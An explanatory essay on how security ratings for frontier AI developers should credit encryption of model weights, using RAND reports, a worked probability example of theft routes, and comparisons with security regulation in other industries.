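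Side channels are unintended signals such as power consumption, sound or radio emissions. RAND reports that many people think it infeasible to leak a whole set of weights this way, because the signals carry so little data. A key is small enough to leak, though, and RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment. An attacker who already has the ciphertext can then decrypt the weights, so encryption earns no credit against side-channel attacks.

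Whether encryption should earn credit against a military takeover was another close decision. On the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. A developer that cut the power and destroyed its keys in time would leave the occupiers with only ciphertext. But soldiers can keep machines running and force staff to cooperate, and a rating shouldn't assume that the developer will act before they take control.

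Attacks on the access control system include attacks on encryption itself, and a rating can hardly credit encryption with stopping those. A second cipher with separately held keys could sometimes stop them. Confidential computing would move some software attacks on hosts into the middle column, but only if the attacker has no physical access to the hardware.

Encryption helps with nine of the 38 attack vectors, or 24 per cent, but that share doesn't measure how much it reduces risk, because attackers use some vectors more often than others. According to RAND, more than 11 per cent of over 20,000 publicly reported US data breaches involved unintentional disclosure by the organisation, and almost 12 per cent had some physical element. Encryption can help with both kinds, but RAND doesn't estimate how many of these breaches it would have prevented.

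### Four routes to the weights

RAND points out that different kinds of attack can be independent paths to the weights, and that spending more on defending against one does not make up for a gap in the defenses against another. An invented example shows how this affects the value of encryption.

Suppose a developer faces four independent routes to theft. Each year, thieves have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding through storage, 5 per cent through network links, 10 per cent through compute hosts and 5 per cent through insiders. The developer keeps its weights only if all four routes fail, so the chance of at least one theft is

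1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95) = 26.9 per cent.

The table repeats the calculation for different defences. Ordinary encryption cuts the storage and link risks tenfold, and perfect encryption removes them.

| Defences | Storage | Links | Hosts | Insiders | Theft within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 26.9% |
| Encryption | 1% | 0.5% | 10% | 5% | 15.8% |
| Perfect encryption | 0% | 0% | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
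| Strong host and insider controls only | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1% | 16.2% |
| Strong host and insider controls, with encryption | 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 1% | 3.5% |

The same encryption removes 41 per cent of the risk when hosts and insiders are poorly controlled, and 79 per cent when they are well controlled. A rating that gives encryption a fixed number of points will therefore overvalue it in a weak system or undervalue it in a strong one.

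Once ordinary encryption is in place, improving it lowers risk only slightly. Making it perfect would lower the yearly risk by 1.3 percentage points, from 15.8 to 14.5 per cent. Halving the risk from hosts would lower the yearly risk by 4.7 points, so a developer with money for one more project should spend it on the hosts.

### When the attacker chooses the easiest route

The calculation assumes that closing one route does not affect the others. This is roughly true of opportunists. Someone who buys a discarded drive online and finds it encrypted is unlikely to recruit an engineer instead.

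A state that wants a particular model will try another route if one is blocked. Suppose it makes one attempt a year, by the easiest route, and the percentages are now its chances of success per attempt. Without any of the defences, its best chance is 10 per cent, through storage or a host. With encryption alone, it can attack a host and still have a 10 per cent chance, so the weights are no safer from it.

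If the developer has already strengthened its hosts and insider controls, however, encryption reduces the attacker's best chance of success from 10 per cent, through storage, to no more than 1 per cent by any route. Without those other defences, encryption does not reduce this attacker's best chance at all.

Most attackers probably fall somewhere between the opportunist and the state. A criminal group may give up if the easy routes are closed, or may have the skills to try to compromise a host. Raters therefore have to specify the attacker before they can decide how much credit encryption earns.

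### The case that encryption at rest is oversold

The subtitle of Pettitt's 2017 paper for NCC Group calls encryption at rest "not the panacea to data protection". His argument rests largely on breaches in which encryption either worked as designed or would have made no difference. In one, a British building-materials shop sent card numbers over encrypted connections to a processor that encrypted its data, and the shop itself stored only substitute numbers. An attacker edited the shop's payment page so that it also sent each card number to him. He collected the numbers before they reached the processor, so he didn't need to break into its encrypted data.

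Pettitt also mentions dozens of cases in which employees looked up records they had no need to see. The databases were mostly encrypted, but the employees' accounts decrypted the records as usual. He concludes that encryption often doesn't help in the largest breaches, and that organisations often hadn't used it in the small ones where it would have helped.

Those small cases are the best reply to his argument. Greater Manchester Police was fined £150,000 in 2017 after losing three unencrypted DVDs in the post. The DVDs contained interviews with victims of violent or sexual crimes. An insurer lost a storage device holding nearly 60,000 customer records. Pettitt says that strong encryption, with the password sent separately, would have made the loss of the DVDs inconsequential.

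The reply is even stronger for model weights. In Pettitt's examples, a lost disk usually exposes fewer people than a breach of the main database. But a lost disk holding a complete weight file exposes the whole model, so a careless courier can do as much damage as an intruder in the data centre. Encrypting the disk prevents this exposure at very little cost.

Pettitt is right that encryption at rest gets credit for protection it does not provide, but he doesn't argue for leaving the data unencrypted. In the four-route example, encryption alone removes slightly more risk than strong host and insider controls alone, and it is probably much cheaper.

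### Four ways to give credit

We can test the options on three invented developers from the example. Developer A has encryption but weak host and insider controls, and faces a 15.8 per cent risk of theft each year. Developer B has strong host and insider controls but no encryption, and faces 16.2 per cent. Developer C has both, and faces 3.5 per cent.

| Rule | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
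|---|---|---|---|
| A tick for having encryption | Full credit | No credit | Full credit |
| A minimum condition | Lowest levels only | Fails every level | Higher levels are open |
| Credit per attacker position | Strong on storage and links, weak on hosts and insiders | Weak on storage and links, strong on hosts and insiders | Strong on all four |
| Credit only for tested outcomes | Depends on whether testers try hosts and insiders | Depends on whether testers try storage and links | Credit for each route that withstands testing |

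A rating that only ticks a box for having encryption scores A and C the same, although A is more than four times as likely to lose its model. It also scores A and B differently when their risks are almost equal. A single tick also can't show that a developer has met only part of a control. For example, one control in RAND's published AI security list combines encrypting weights with restricting access to authorized personnel, and is listed as a defense against model theft, supply chain attacks and model extraction. A developer that encrypts its weights but lets hundreds of people decrypt them has met only half of that control.

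Adding more ticks doesn't solve the problem. Adobe would have earned one for encryption and another for key separation before attackers stole its users' encrypted passwords in 2013. According to Pettitt, the key has never become public, which suggests that Adobe stored it separately. But Adobe had encrypted identical passwords to identical ciphertext and left users' password hints readable beside them, so a hint that revealed one user's password also revealed it for everyone who had chosen the same one.

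The same weakness affects any score based on the share of controls in place. RAND's SL3 framework has 262 controls. A developer that met 260 would score 99 per cent, even if one of the two it missed left an unencrypted copy of the weights within an attacker's reach.

**A minimum condition** makes encryption compulsory but gives no credit for it beyond the lowest levels. A therefore cannot use its encryption to make up for weak hosts. B fails outright, although it is about as safe as A. That is defensible, because B can fix its problem quickly and cheaply, and its other defences are worth much less until it does. The disadvantage is that stricter encryption measures, such as keys that never leave a protected environment or two separate encryptors on a link, would have to earn credit under another heading.

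**Credit per attacker position** describes all three developers correctly. An assessor grades the developer separately against someone with a stolen drive, an intruder in the storage service, an intruder on a host and so on, and counts encryption only where it changes the result. This takes more expertise than filling in a checklist, and the overall grade depends on how the assessor combines the separate ones. If the assessor averages the chances that each of the four routes stays closed for a year, A gets 96 per cent and C gets 99, so they look almost equally safe. If the overall grade is the lowest of the four, A gets 90 per cent and C still gets 99.

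Under **credit only for tested outcomes**, the rating depends on whether skilled testers could get the weights, not on what the developer says it has installed. Such tests find problems that don't show up in documents. An expert told RAND that automated tests look for leaks in many of the isolated networks that hold US classified information, and that these networks made unintended connections about 300 times a year.

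Testing is much worse at proving that a system is safe. If an attack on a host succeeds one time in ten, a single attempt will miss the weakness 90 per cent of the time. Testers would need 22 independent attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one succeed. Few testers can imitate a state with a billion-dollar budget, so a clean result is weak evidence that a system meets SL5.

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for top-tier testing as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security, and audit protocols for AI companies as the seventh most important. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests and audits, and the paper discloses that the company could benefit from the recommendations.

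Of the four rules, credit per position fits the evidence best, with basic encryption required for any rating and test results counting as the strongest support for each grade. An untested claim about storage can still earn some credit because an assessor can check most of it by inspection, but an untested claim about hosts or insiders should earn very little.

### When one host yields both key and plaintext

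RAND requires more independent security layers at each level from SL3 upwards, so developers have an incentive to count encryption as one of them. Suppose access controls on the storage service have a 10 per cent chance of failing in a year, and encryption has a 1 per cent chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail in a year is 0.1 per cent.

Adding a 5 per cent chance that an intruder takes over a compute host raises the yearly risk to about 5.1 per cent. The host has permission to download the file, receives the data key and holds the plaintext, so one intrusion defeats both layers. The calculation for storage was correct, but it left out this intrusion, which accounts for most of the risk.

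Encryption should count as a layer against someone who steals the encrypted file. It passes RAND's test when examined on its own, because testers given the file with no access controls around it still cannot read it. But encryption would also have to survive the failure of other layers, including host security, and when host security fails, the intruder no longer needs to break the encryption.

Neither using a separate data key for each stored copy nor erasing the key after loading changes this, because the plaintext weights stay in the host's memory.

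Confidential computing can restore some independence between layers, so an assessor could count it as a layer against remote intruders, but not against a technician who can open the server. In each case, it helps the developer to ask whether any single account, machine or person could defeat two of its layers at once.

### Evidence an assessor should ask for

An **inventory of copies** comes first, because every later answer depends on it. It should cover backups, training checkpoints, researchers' copies, compressed versions, disks in transit and every running replica. The assessor should also search the storage systems for very large files and compare the results with the inventory to find any forgotten copies.

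The developer should then show where decryption happens, using a diagram of every machine or program that turns ciphertext into plaintext, including backup software, network proxies and engineers' workstations. Where the diagram is labeled "encrypted at rest", the developer should specify whether the storage service or its own software does the encrypting. Either the diagram or the inventory is wrong if plaintext appears anywhere the inventory doesn't list.

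For **decrypt permission**, the assessor needs an export from the KMS itself, not a list typed up by a manager. It should include people who can grant the permission, change the loading code or open an emergency account. Experts told RAND that people in operations, legal departments or law enforcement sometimes have emergency access to all relevant encryption keys. RAND worries about this partly because some of those departments know little about technology and are easier to attack. Comparing the export with a few months of KMS logs will show which accounts have the permission but never use it, and the developer can remove most of those immediately.

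An assessor can test **key separation** directly by restoring a backup on a machine without access to the KMS, where it should be unreadable. The assessor should also search code and shared documents for keys, because people leave secrets in both. RAND cites figures that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes uploaded to GitHub contain unprotected secrets, and that 49 per cent of employees save passwords in plaintext documents. Pettitt reports that in the Ashley Madison breach, a secret that protected the company's remote network access was on a shared drive that any employee account could open.

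Finally, **test results** are useful only with a description of the test. The assessor needs to know when it took place, who did it, what access they started with and which routes they tried. If the testers started outside the company and never reached a host, their results don't show how secure the hosts are. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for a well-funded outside team that can see the design and code and also acts as an insider. The developer should report the failures as well as the successes, and say what it fixed afterwards.

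### Lessons from other industries

Asking for good evidence doesn't guarantee getting it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, compared American schemes that impose security standards in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and card payments. It found that a scheme needs a capable organisation to run it, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. Schemes that were weak in any of these had more gaps in security.

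Letting organisations assess their own security has worked badly. The US health department at first relied mainly on self-assessments to enforce its rules on medical data. When it began auditing a sample of organisations, it found widespread non-compliance, and many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Department of Defense let its contractors certify their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that they had not consistently implemented the required controls. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to qualify for contracts. A developer's statement that it encrypts its weights deserves similar caution. Most of the evidence above comes from systems that an assessor can examine directly.

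Independent checks can fail too. The health department's investigative staff shrank by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and breaches rose, and its inspector general found the audits too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic records. In card payments, some approved scanning tools missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. An audit that looked only at stored weight files would also be too narrow, even if done carefully.

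Mitch and colleagues also compare two ways of writing requirements. Prescriptive rules state what to do, which makes them easy to follow and check, but companies may treat them as boxes to tick. Outcome-based rules state what a company must achieve and let it decide how, which suits varied organisations but takes more skill to assess. A security rating for model weights probably needs both. Prescriptive rules suit key length, key storage and encryption of backups, because good practice is much the same everywhere. Outcome-based rules are better for protecting hosts and controlling insiders, which depend on how each developer works. With both kinds in one rating, assessors may spend most of their time on the encryption rules because those are the easiest to check.

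Requirements also go out of date. A 2020 review found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and that some plants no longer found it relevant. AI hardware changes much faster than chemical plants. A rating that gave credit for a processor's confidential mode in early 2025 would have needed revision by that autumn, when researchers published cheap attacks on it.

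A rating also needs consequences. The organisation that sets standards for the North American power grid could not compel companies to follow them until Congress gave it enforcement powers in 2005. But a slow scheme can drive people away. Some federal agencies used uncertified cloud services because the government's approval process took so long.

Mitch and colleagues could not say which kind of scheme produces the best security, because there is little public data on how well the companies involved protect themselves. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI developers. Their evidence is better on how schemes fail than on how much protection a good scheme adds.
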